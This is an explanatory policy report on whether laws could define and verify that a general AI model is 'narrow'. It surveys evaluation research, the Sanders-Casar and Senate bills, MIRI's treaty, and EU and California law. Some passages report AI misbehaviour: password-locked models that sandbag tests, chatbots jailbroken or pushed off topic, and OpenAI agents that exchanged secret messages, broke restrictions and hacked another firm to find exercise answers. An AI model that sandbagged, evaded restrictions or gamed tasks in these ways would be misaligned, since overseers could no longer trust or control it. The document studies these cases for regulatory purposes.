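# Could a regulator legally define and verify that a general AI model is narrow?

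## What would it mean for a general model to be narrow?

Narrow AI is software for one task or a few similar ones. Examples include programs that play chess, rank search results or forecast rain. A general-purpose model can competently do many different kinds of task, including ones nobody built it for. ChatGPT and its rivals run on general-purpose models, and so do many products that look specialized.

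Some proposals for regulating AI would permit only narrow models, or would require developers to remove dangerous abilities from general ones. Such a rule can work only if a legislature can define the required property in terms a court can apply, and an inspector can check whether a particular model has it. Both depend on what "narrow" means, and people use the word for at least three different things, some much harder to prove than others.

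*Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre's essay against building human-level general AI, treats generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), intelligence and autonomy as three separate properties. A system can therefore be highly capable and still narrow, as chess programs have been for decades.

### One set of weights, many abilities

A chess program takes in a position and outputs a move, and a weather model takes in readings of temperature, pressure and wind and outputs a forecast. A user can't ask either one about capital gains. Systems with one fixed task are also comparatively easy to inspect. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which developers gather past cases with known answers, train the software to reproduce those answers, and hold back some cases for testing. Because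 the task and the expected inputs are known in advance, a second evaluator can rerun the test and should get the same score.

Language models are made by a different process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes it. In the first stage, pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a web of simple connected units, and has it predict missing pieces of text. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections. These strengths are the model's weights, a long list of numbers. The procedure has no separate step for each subject, but a network gets better at predicting the next word of a tax guide, a chemistry paper and a French novel if it learns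 some tax, chemistry and French, and everything it learns is stored in the same weights.

A general model's abilities are not stored in separate compartments. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks on two families of artificial puzzles, then removed the units that mattered least to one family. A little more training often restored part of the network's skill at the other. In some runs the two skills separated cleanly, and the outcome varied with the random starting point of training. These were toy networks, but they show why a developer cannot count on finding a model's knowledge of chemistry in one place and deleting it.

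Developers sometimes build a specialist model from scratch. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need a model trained on internet text. But Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent system in any given field is now a general one, and that a firm wanting a specialist typically fine-tunes a general model by training it further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning changes what the model does well and how it answers, but Wang and colleagues still count the result as general-purpose because it uses the broad internal representation that pre-training produced. The EU's AI Act similarly applies its definition of a general-purpose model "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

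A model that seems narrow can still be classed as general-purpose. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of biological molecules and cannot hold a conversation, but Bengio and colleagues class it as general-purpose because scientists can adapt similar models to a range of other tasks in biology.

A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it, including the interface, filters and tools. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models. Much of what makes a product look narrow is part of the system, not the model, and whether it stays in place depends on who holds the weights. If the weights are closed, users can reach the model only through an interface that the developer or its customer controls. If the weights are open, meaning the developer has published them, anyone can download the model, run it without the filters and fine-tune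 it.

### Three meanings and one tax assistant

A company that sells help with income tax might pay for access to a general language model, instruct it to answer tax questions and decline the rest, perhaps fine-tune it on thousands of worked examples, and put the result on its website as a tax assistant. Anthropic's customer case study *Intuit helps millions of customers confidently file taxes with federal tax explainers* describes a similar product, the assistant in Intuit's TurboTax software, which used Anthropic's general model Claude to explain tax calculations to millions of people.

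The tax assistant is narrow in use because the company sells and deploys it for one purpose, whatever else the model could do. An inspector can prove this from the marketing, the contract with the model's developer and the standing instructions, without running the model. But the same use can be described broadly or narrowly. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. It looks very general if its use is described as "social media", but narrow if its use is described as "next-token prediction", meaning guessing the next fragment of text. The tax assistant's use could likewise be described as "explaining entries on a federal return", "household finance" or "answering written questions", and the company's lawyers will choose the description that suits the company.

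There is a serious case for regulating only how a general model is used. Wang and colleagues argue that rules should target applications and their effects, because the features all of a model's applications share, such as the model's size and the computing behind it, are poor guides to the harm in any one of them. This seems right for harms that arise when the product does its advertised job, such as wrong advice about a deduction. But regulating use does little about a user who wants the tax assistant to do something else.

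A model is narrow in behaviour if it normally answers only within one domain, even though it may still have wider abilities. Ordinary tests can check this by asking many questions on and off the topic and counting which ones the model answers. Some commercial chatbots have publicly failed to stay on topic. The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* reports that a shopping assistant for the clothing retailer Gap answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, and that its supplier, the startup Sierra, apologised. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens*, the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-service bot solved coding problems and wrote Python, and one developer repackaged it as a free language model.

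Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at scale in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote instructions that turned general models into 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a bank helper and a human-resources helper. They then gave each assistant questions from its own domain, 3,351 exam questions from other domains, and the same exam questions disguised to look as if they belonged to the assistant's domain. Llama-3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, accepted 99.6% of the in-domain questions. It refused 69.7% of the plain off-topic questions but only 4.2% of the disguised ones. Some closed models did far better. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more than 99% of both kinds and Claude Opus 4.1 about 95%, though GPT-5 accepted over a third of the disguised questions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Even a high score did not guarantee that a model would stay within its role. Lei and colleagues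 reworked a prompt further and got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside their assigned roles.

So the tax assistant is probably partly narrow in behaviour, and a few lines of text can greatly change how narrow it is. Adding a one-sentence reminder of the standing instructions after the user's message raised Llama's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%. After the human-resources helper running on the same model answered a single disguised question, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. Narrowness that changes this easily depends more on the conversation than on the model's weights.

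A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) give the example of a health-advice chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud, then supplies a five-point plan when a string of odd characters is added to the request. They write that existing guardrails offer no guarantee against this, and their own method tries to provide one. They calculate that a service handling ten requests a second, and able to tolerate one forbidden answer a year, might need the probability of such an answer to be on the order of one in a billion per request. Ordinary tests fall far short of showing that. If an assistant refused all 3,351 off-topic questions in a test, the result would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 1,100, and it would not cover an attacker's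 questions, which are unlike those in the test.

In the most demanding sense, a model is narrow in capability if it cannot perform outside its domain even when someone makes a stated effort to get it to. The tax assistant fails this test outright because it runs on the same general model that writes code and explains chemistry for the developer's other customers. Instructing the model to decline chemistry questions does not remove its knowledge of chemistry.

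To prove narrowness in capability, a tester has to attempt elicitation, the work of drawing out the most a model can do, by prompting, tools or further training. An ordinary test cannot stand in for this, because a model can score badly for reasons other than inability. Password-locked models are the cleanest demonstration. Researchers train a model to answer correctly when a certain string appears in the prompt and to underperform when it does not. Anyone who tests it without the string sees an ignorant model. Yet fine-tuning on a small number of correct demonstrations recovers the hidden ability, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). (Sandbagging is performing below true ability on a test, by the developer's design or through the model's own behaviour.)

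Specialisation can also make a model look narrow unintentionally. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), fine-tuning a small Qwen model on medicine raised its medical scores but drastically cut its mathematical reasoning scores. Of 14 pairings of a model with a fine-tuning task, 13 showed a collapse on at least one benchmark. The paper presents a way to repair such damage without retraining, by comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning. An inspector who saw only the scores might conclude that the medical model had become narrow, even though its lost abilities may be recoverable.

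*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) suggests that recovery is often possible because much of the early loss is a loss of access to knowledge the model still has. As a model trained on new facts, its recall of old ones could collapse, return while training continued on the new facts alone, and only then erode permanently. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts. The slower erosion was a real loss, so fine-tuning does destroy some knowledge, but a drop in test scores does not show how much.

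Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, a tester must decide how hard to try to bring it out. Google DeepMind's researchers, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), aim for an effort comparable to what a motivated bad actor would make. They concede that there is always another way to improve a score, so there is no clear point at which to stop. But the test needs some limit, because enough further training could teach the model the ability the tester was looking for. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for distinguishing fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches it a new one, and calls for more experiments on the distinction.

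A claim that a model's capabilities are narrow therefore needs an effort budget, which states how much money, computing, data and skill a tester may use. For example, an inspector can check the claim that "two engineers and a chemist, with $50,000 and a month, could not get this model to pass this chemistry exam", but not the claim that "this model cannot do organic chemistry".

### Only these things, or everything but those

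A rule can also define narrowness by listing either what a model can do or what it can't. Allow-list narrowness means that a model can do only the listed things, such as tax work. Block-list narrowness means that it can do everything except the listed things, as when a developer removes knowledge of dangerous viruses from a model that still writes poetry, code and tax returns. People wouldn't ordinarily call the second model narrow, because it is still general-purpose.

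A block-list is easier to verify than an allow-list. It names the capabilities to look for, so a tester can spend all their effort on virology, for example. To verify an allow-list, a tester must show that the model lacks every capability not on the list, and that set has no clear limit. Lei and colleagues met this difficulty even when testing only behaviour. They judged it infeasible to try every kind of off-topic question, so they sampled from a broad collection of exams. The advantage of an allow-list is that it also covers dangers nobody thought to list.

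A list of subjects is also hard to define within a single subject. To help with tax, a model must read ordinary English, do arithmetic, follow a statute, and understand what a customer means by a divorce, a farm or a rental flat. Those skills are useful for many other tasks, so a model with all of them is already some way towards being general. Whoever drafts the list has to decide whether "tax" includes them.

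*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) tests an allow-list by training a pretrained model to keep one domain and forget the rest. Pretraining was necessary because models trained from random weights on only the retained domain's data never learned basic language and scored nearly zero. The treated model could follow varied instructions within its domain and lost harmless abilities outside it, as an allow-list requires. But after the researchers fine-tuned it on 400 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, attacks that sought harmful responses succeeded about 40% of the time. They concluded that the method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and they recommend it where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards. A developer can try to enforce that condition if it keeps the model's weights closed, but not if it publishes them.

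## Who wants to require narrower models, and what would they require?

Five recent proposals would restrict general-purpose AI by law or treaty. Two are bills in the US Congress, and one is Aguirre's essay. The other two are plans for international control, one from the campaign group ControlAI and one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The proposals mostly limit how capable a general model may become and exempt narrow models. One of the bills also has a block-list. None of the five would require developers to build allow-list models, which could do tax work, say, and nothing else.

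### A ban on outdoing people at most things

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would forbid anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as a system that outdoes human thinking in most domains or tasks, or that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or take away its power.

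The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had issued a summary with looser wording three weeks earlier. That summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level or better performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". According to Stan, the introduced text uses "most" instead of "a broad range". Neither Stan nor Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the clause about modification.

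These differences are large. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that general-purpose systems had already matched typical humans on a wide variety of tasks, so the summary's wording arguably covers chatbots that companies have sold for years. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, the company's president said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which means roughly human-level ability across all kinds of tasks. Beating people at most tasks is a higher standard, but a court would still want to know which people the model has to beat. Aguirre makes the same complaint about the phrase "human-level AI".

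The clause on modification matters most for a rule about narrowness. Without it, a company could take a forbidden model, instruct it to answer only tax questions, and argue that the product exhibits no ability outside tax. The clause would also require the company to show that nobody could easily undo the instruction, which moves the test from narrow behaviour towards narrow capability. The statute's drafters would still need to replace "easily" with a specific amount of effort.

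The phrase predates Sanders and Casar. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used it in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), with a stricter definition. Under their bill, AI is superintelligent only if it has, or someone can easily give it, all of these characteristics:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods towards broad goals.
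- It can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

A highly capable general model that only answered questions would lack the first characteristic, unless someone could easily make it autonomous. That exception is big because it may be hard to build a very general and capable intelligence that people can't easily make autonomous. Aguirre concedes this, though his whole scheme depends on keeping autonomy and generality apart. The third characteristic requires only a potential and a plausible route, so a tester could almost never rule it out.

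But the Senate bill's definition doesn't ban anything. The bill requires anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supply code, training data and weights on request. Deploying a system without complying costs at least $1 million a day. Superintelligence comes up only in the department's own assignments, which include helping Congress judge whether AI might reach it and drafting options for preventing it, up to nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

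So the bill would leave every model legal, broad or narrow, as long as its developer cooperated. It would add a government team that tests models with attacks at least as strong as the jailbreaks it expects in the real world, and any stricter law would need such a team. In March 2026, Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn had cosponsored the bill, which was still in committee.

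### Taking out listed abilities

Sanders and Casar also want to restrict particular abilities. Their summary proposes a new cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle and "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Roll Call reports that the bill as introduced would ban systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for.

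This is block-list narrowness, since a model could keep every ability that isn't on the list. But some of the listed abilities would be harder to remove than others. Weapons design depends on a body of knowledge that a developer might hope to remove and a tester can ask about. Deceiving people draws on skills that any useful assistant has, since a model that can write a novel can also write a convincing falsehood. Similarly, a model that can administer a server can probably stop the process meant to switch it off. A developer can train a model not to do these things, which would make it narrow in behaviour, but removing the ability itself would also remove a good deal of ordinary competence.

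"Unauthorised" cyberattacks are harder still. Security firms pay people to break into their clients' networks, which would be a crime without the clients' permission. The model's weights are the same with or without that permission, so an agency can't inspect a model for the ability to attack without authorisation. The agency could instead order a developer to remove the ability to attack networks at all, or require controls on who uses it.

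The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for firms.

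Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But the pause depends on how much computing is used to train a model, regardless of how broad the model is. It would apply to a specialist medical model trained at that scale, but not to a small general chatbot.

The bill had no number when Roll Call covered its introduction. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

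### Narrowness as a way out of liability

Aguirre would rather give developers incentives to build narrow systems than order them to do so. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. Under his proposal, anyone who built or ran such a system would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for the harm it did even if they had taken reasonable care. All the firms involved would be jointly liable, and in some cases individuals could face criminal charges. Courts could also halt work that endangered the public.

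A developer that showed its system lacked one of the three properties would face only ordinary liability, which depends on fault. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow. A modest personal assistant may be autonomous and general but not very capable, and a powerful general model may be passive, able to answer questions but largely unable to act. Aguirre calls these exemptions safe harbours. To claim one, a developer would have to make a safety case, a documented argument that the system is small, weak, narrow or passive, or that it comes with strong enough guarantees of safety and control. As regulators took over from the courts, the safe harbours would become the lighter tiers of a licensing system. The system's requirements would range from notification alone in the lowest tier to numerical safety guarantees before development began in the highest.

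The best feature of this scheme is that it puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the weights and the engineers, rather than on the regulator. The company would have to show that its model isn't general.

But Aguirre defines "narrow" loosely. He suggests that a developer might spend half of a computing budget on general pre-training and half on a narrower range of tasks, which would give superhuman skill in that range, backed up by "near-human general intelligence". For an inspector's purposes, such a model would be general-purpose. He also favours composite systems, in which several limited components combine into a general, highly capable whole that people can monitor. An inspector might pass each component as narrow even though the whole is general, so the safe harbour needs a rule about whether the components or the whole must be narrow.

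He is much stricter about open weights. He would not exempt open models from safety criteria, and he would have regulators assume that people will remove any guardrail they can from a widely available model. On that assumption, instructions or filters could never be enough for a general model with published weights to qualify as narrow.

### Counting chips instead of testing abilities

Aguirre proposes hard caps on computing power to back up liability. Such caps are the main instrument of the treaty MIRI proposes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. The proposals set their thresholds very far apart.

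| Computing used (FLOP) | What would follow | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring | Scher and colleagues |
| Above 10²³ | Ban on post-training, the further training of an already trained model | MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban on all training | Scher and colleagues |
| Above 10²⁵ | Developer must report the total | Aguirre |
| 10²⁵ or more | Temporary pause, then charters | Sanders-Casar bill, as Stan reports it |
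| Above 10²⁶ | Compulsory federal testing | U.S. Senate bill |
| Above 10²⁷ | Ban, at a level regulators could adjust | Aguirre |

By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4. MIRI's treaty would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could lawfully repeat any of those training runs. People could still use current AI, so the treaty would stop developers from training more capable models without making existing ones narrower.

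Scher and colleagues have practical reasons for limiting scale. Nobody knows how much training it takes to reach a dangerous level of ability, so they set the limit low. Training a leading model also takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Most of them are Nvidia designs that TSMC manufactures on machines made only by ASML. The treaty would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware, to be kept in a monitored facility.

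A rule based on tested ability would also come late, because testing requires a finished model. Aguirre points out that once a developer has spent heavily on a system, there is enormous pressure to use it, and somebody may leak or steal it. By contrast, a developer can declare the size of a training run before it starts.

But computing is a poor measure of ability over time, because better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for the largest models, then after five years 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what took 10²⁷ at the start. The treaty therefore also restricts research on more efficient chips and on training methods that would greatly cut the computing needed for superintelligence.

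It also lets the coalition's technical body test new models to decide whether the thresholds should change. In an emergency, the body's director could immediately change key thresholds for up to 30 days. Changes would take much longer under the Senate bill, because the Energy Secretary could propose a different trigger but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect.

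The treaty's limits are based on counting chips, which avoids most arguments about whether a given model is narrow, but its exemptions raise some of them again. According to MIRI's summary, the article on research permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. Scientific discovery is a very broad category to treat as narrow. The technical body could also authorise specialised training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes. A laboratory that wanted to train a large medical model would have to persuade the body that the result would be narrow, and the body would need some way to check.

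ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, also proposes a ceiling, despite its name. As Aguirre describes it, all frontier development would go through a single international entity under strong international institutions, with categorical prohibitions instead of graduated restrictions. He would endorse the plan, but he thinks it needs even more political will than his own proposal does.

### The case for a mandate, and its costs

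Supporters of these measures argue that developers are losing control of what they build. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites an incident, made public in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI gained internet access, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios adds that the agents hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find answers to an assignment OpenAI had given them in a safety exercise. Sanders's office also says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic once promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but have taken no meaningful steps to keep those promises.

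This is good evidence that a leading developer can lose track of its own agents, but weaker evidence that requiring narrower models would solve the problem. The trouble came from autonomy combined with skill at hacking, and a system limited to computer security might have done the same.

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, while the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Anyone who accepts a figure even close to that has a strong reason to want a ceiling on general ability. They have less reason to want a block-list, because a model without knowledge of weapons could still be capable enough to cause extinction.

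Scher and colleagues count the benefits lost under a ceiling among the drawbacks of their treaty. Aguirre thinks that "we may lose surprisingly little". Some of the most capable scientific systems are narrow and take little computing to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. Aguirre sees a real drawback in that scientists with such tools would find cures more slowly than a superintelligence might, but humanity could still build more general systems later if somebody showed how to do it safely.

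AlphaFold is a favorable example, however, because predicting a protein's shape has a fixed kind of input, a fixed kind of output and many solved cases to learn from. Aguirre admits that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough, even though driving sounds equally narrow. Michaud and colleagues observe that the best system in a given field is now a general one, which also suggests that the loss would be bigger than Aguirre expects.

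Foreign competition is a harder problem for a law that binds only one country. In the week the bill appeared, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead of China. Scher and colleagues, who strongly favor a halt, estimate that an American pause alone might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years.

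The Sanders-Casar bill would have the government seek international agreements, but it would start the pause at home without waiting for them. Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged this objection and said that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair argument for regulation, but it doesn't address China. Aguirre does address China, arguing that nobody could control a superintelligence, so the race would only determine which nation it "gets first". This will persuade people who already think superintelligence is uncontrollable, but for everyone else, six months is a small gain from a pause.

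This objection is weaker against a block-list. An American company gives up little business if its model can't help design a nerve agent. But if a foreign developer publishes the weights of a model that can, the American rule won't protect anyone from that model.

A narrow model can still be dangerous. A model that only designs viruses is very narrow, and an allow-list that included virology would permit it. Aguirre accepts this and says that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher licensing tier even if it is narrow and passive.

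Computing thresholds would miss such a model. GPT-4 took somewhat more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so by Aguirre's comparison AlphaFold took somewhere above 10²⁰, far below even the level at which MIRI's treaty would begin monitoring. Scher and colleagues list new biological weapons among the dangers of AI, but they think humanity could probably survive that kind of catastrophe, and they aim the treaty at catastrophes humanity could not survive. Their position is consistent, but it leaves biological design tools to other laws. A rule based on what a model can help people do could cover these tools. The Sanders-Casar ban on systems that help design weapons might do so, if it applies to small specialised models as well as to the large general ones its sponsors talk about.

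## How do existing laws separate narrow AI from general AI?

Legislators in Europe and the United States have already tried to define the difference between narrow and general AI. The EU's AI Act defines general-purpose models and leaves specialised ones out. A California statute on companion chatbots exempts some single-purpose bots, and a bill before the US Senate would exempt software that is "unable to respond" outside a narrow purpose. None of the three forbids general models. The distinction determines which companies must keep records, warn users or check ages, so a wrong classification has fairly minor consequences. Companies would fight much harder over the same wording if it determined whether they could release a model at all.

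### The EU's test

Article 3(63) of the AI Act covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", provided that developers can build it into a variety of other products. The article sets no number of tasks and has no rule for deciding whether two activities are distinct tasks. Explaining a tax deduction and explaining a tax credit could count as two tasks or as parts of one task, tax help.

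The AI Act's recitals explain its articles without creating duties of their own. Recital 97 bases the definition of a general-purpose model on what the model can do, and distinguishes models from systems. Under Recital 98, size is a sign of generality, and a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (weights) and was trained on a large amount of data. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly produce many kinds of content.

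The European Commission, which enforces these rules, gives a rough test in its *General FAQ*. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose that threshold because training a billion-parameter model on a large dataset typically takes about that much compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so a model of that size reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion fragments.

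Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's commentary, reports that the draft set the threshold ten times lower. It also reports that the Commission regards language as a strong sign of generality because of its role in reasoning and communication. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission preferred one figure that developers can estimate to a list of tasks or abilities. A single figure avoids arguments over which tasks are distinct, unless someone claims an exception.

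A model above the threshold still falls outside the definition if it lacks significant generality, and one below it is covered if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. Freshfields gives speech transcription and image upscaling as examples of tasks too narrow to count, and the *Overview* adds weather forecasting and gaming.

Transcription is the most instructive of these because a large transcription model produces text and so could meet both halves of the rough test. It is still narrow because it only writes down what somebody said. An inspector can see this from the kinds of input it takes and output it gives, as with a chess program. But none of the four examples is a language model confined to one subject, which is the case a regulator would find hard.

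Under this test, the model inside the tax assistant from the first section is clearly general-purpose, so its developer has to document it, publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy. The tax company's instructions and filters don't change that, and its fine-tuning almost certainly uses too little computing power to make the company responsible for a new model.

A tax model trained from scratch would be harder to classify. If it wrote answers in English and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, the Commission would initially treat it as general. The developer could argue that the model handles only tax, but the guidelines provide for a case-by-case assessment and give no score to settle the matter. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has worked on a way to measure generality.

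The 10²³ test still seems to apply after the 2026 changes. In July the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left the main duties for general-purpose models generally unchanged, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two later dates, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but describes the same threshold. The later dates may reflect formal adoption, which the *Overview* says the Commission planned to do after translating the text.

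The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. But its guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can rule authoritatively on what "significant generality" means.

### California's companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, became law in October 2025. Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. They must also tell users that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and at least every three hours they must remind known minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

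The statute defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Almost any product built on a modern language model might be capable of that, so a lot depends on the exemptions. There are three:

- A bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, or technical assistance.
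- A bot inside a video game that is "limited to replies related to the video game" and "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on anything unrelated to the game.
- A stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, that doesn't sustain a relationship with the user or produce output likely to stir emotion.

The tax assistant probably qualifies for the first, because answering a customer's questions about a return is customer service, and explaining a figure on a form looks like analysis of source information.

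But the statute leaves open whose use counts. Chipotle used its bot for customer service, but customers also got it to solve coding problems, so whether it was used only for customer service depends on whether their use counts. The same problem arises when nobody is abusing the product. *The Chatbot Moment*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that follows data and AI law, observes that a support bot may also answer general questions or drift into broader conversation.

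The right to sue makes this ambiguity more serious. Suppose a customer tells the tax assistant that she wants to die and it responds badly. The company will argue that the assistant is exempt because it was used only for customer service. The customer's lawyer will produce the conversation, which was not about customer service. A court could easily have to decide what "used only for" means.

The game exemption combines an allow-list with a block-list. The bot may only discuss the game, and some subjects are forbidden even if the game is about them. For example, in a game about a soldier home from war, a character who talks about trauma would not qualify, because its replies would concern mental health even though they relate to the game.

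Taken literally, the exemption's "cannot" requirement would mostly exempt bots that the statute doesn't cover anyway. The requirement is hard to meet for a game character that runs on a general model. A character with a fixed script can meet it, because it can't discuss self-harm unless a writer included the topic. But a scripted character doesn't give adaptive, human-like responses, so it was never a companion chatbot under the statute.

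### The GUARD Act

The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), or GUARD Act, would ban minors from using AI companions and impose lighter duties on chatbots in general. It defines a chatbot as software that accepts open-ended input and generates responses that are "not fully predetermined". Software is excluded if its responses are "limited to contextualized replies" and it is also "unable to respond on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose".

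*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, announced the Judiciary Committee's unanimous approval on 30 April. The committee reported the bill to the full Senate on 11 May. A week earlier, PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026) noted that the Senate had not scheduled a vote. The committee rewrote much of the bill but left the exemption unchanged, as shown in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), which prints the original and new texts side by side.

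The bill does not define "contextualized replies". Every reply from a language model depends on its context, so in its ordinary sense the phrase excludes nothing. The drafters presumably meant replies tied to the product's setting, such as a shop chatbot's answers about the shop.

The second condition is a problem for the tax assistant because a customer who rewords a question may still get an answer about chemistry or divorce. If that counts as being able to respond on a range of topics, the assistant is a chatbot under the bill. The company would then have to tell each customer, at the start of every conversation, that the assistant "does not provide medical, legal, financial, or psychological services", which is an odd disclosure for a tax assistant. If the company left it out, it would risk a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation.

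### What each phrase would take to prove

The same tax assistant is therefore probably narrow in California and possibly not narrow under the GUARD Act, while the model inside it is general in the EU. This is partly because Article 3(63) applies to the model, whereas both American texts apply to the product. A filter on the product can change its classification under the American texts but doesn't affect the model's classification in the EU.

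The other reason is the wording, because each phrase calls for different evidence.

| Phrase | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| "used only for" | Marketing, contracts and instructions, with logs of real conversations | Logs of people using the product for something else |
| "limited to" | A large sample of off-topic questions that the product refuses | Off-topic answers in the same test |
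| "unable to" or "cannot" | Serious attempts at elicitation that fail | One attempt that succeeds |

A company can prove "used only for" largely from its own records, but proving "limited to" requires a test and a decision about how many failures are too many. A court might reasonably say that the Gemini assistants that Lei and colleagues tested were limited to their subjects, and that the easily fooled Llama assistants were not. But at a busy company, an assistant with a 99% refusal rate would still give thousands of off-topic answers a day, so it is hard to say that even the Gemini assistants are unable to go off topic.

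"Unable" could mean that an ordinary customer can't get an answer by asking plain questions. It could also mean that a determined person can't get one with a jailbreak, or, if the company has published the weights, that nobody could fine-tune the model to answer. These are very different standards, and the bill doesn't specify which one applies, so it lacks the effort budget described earlier.

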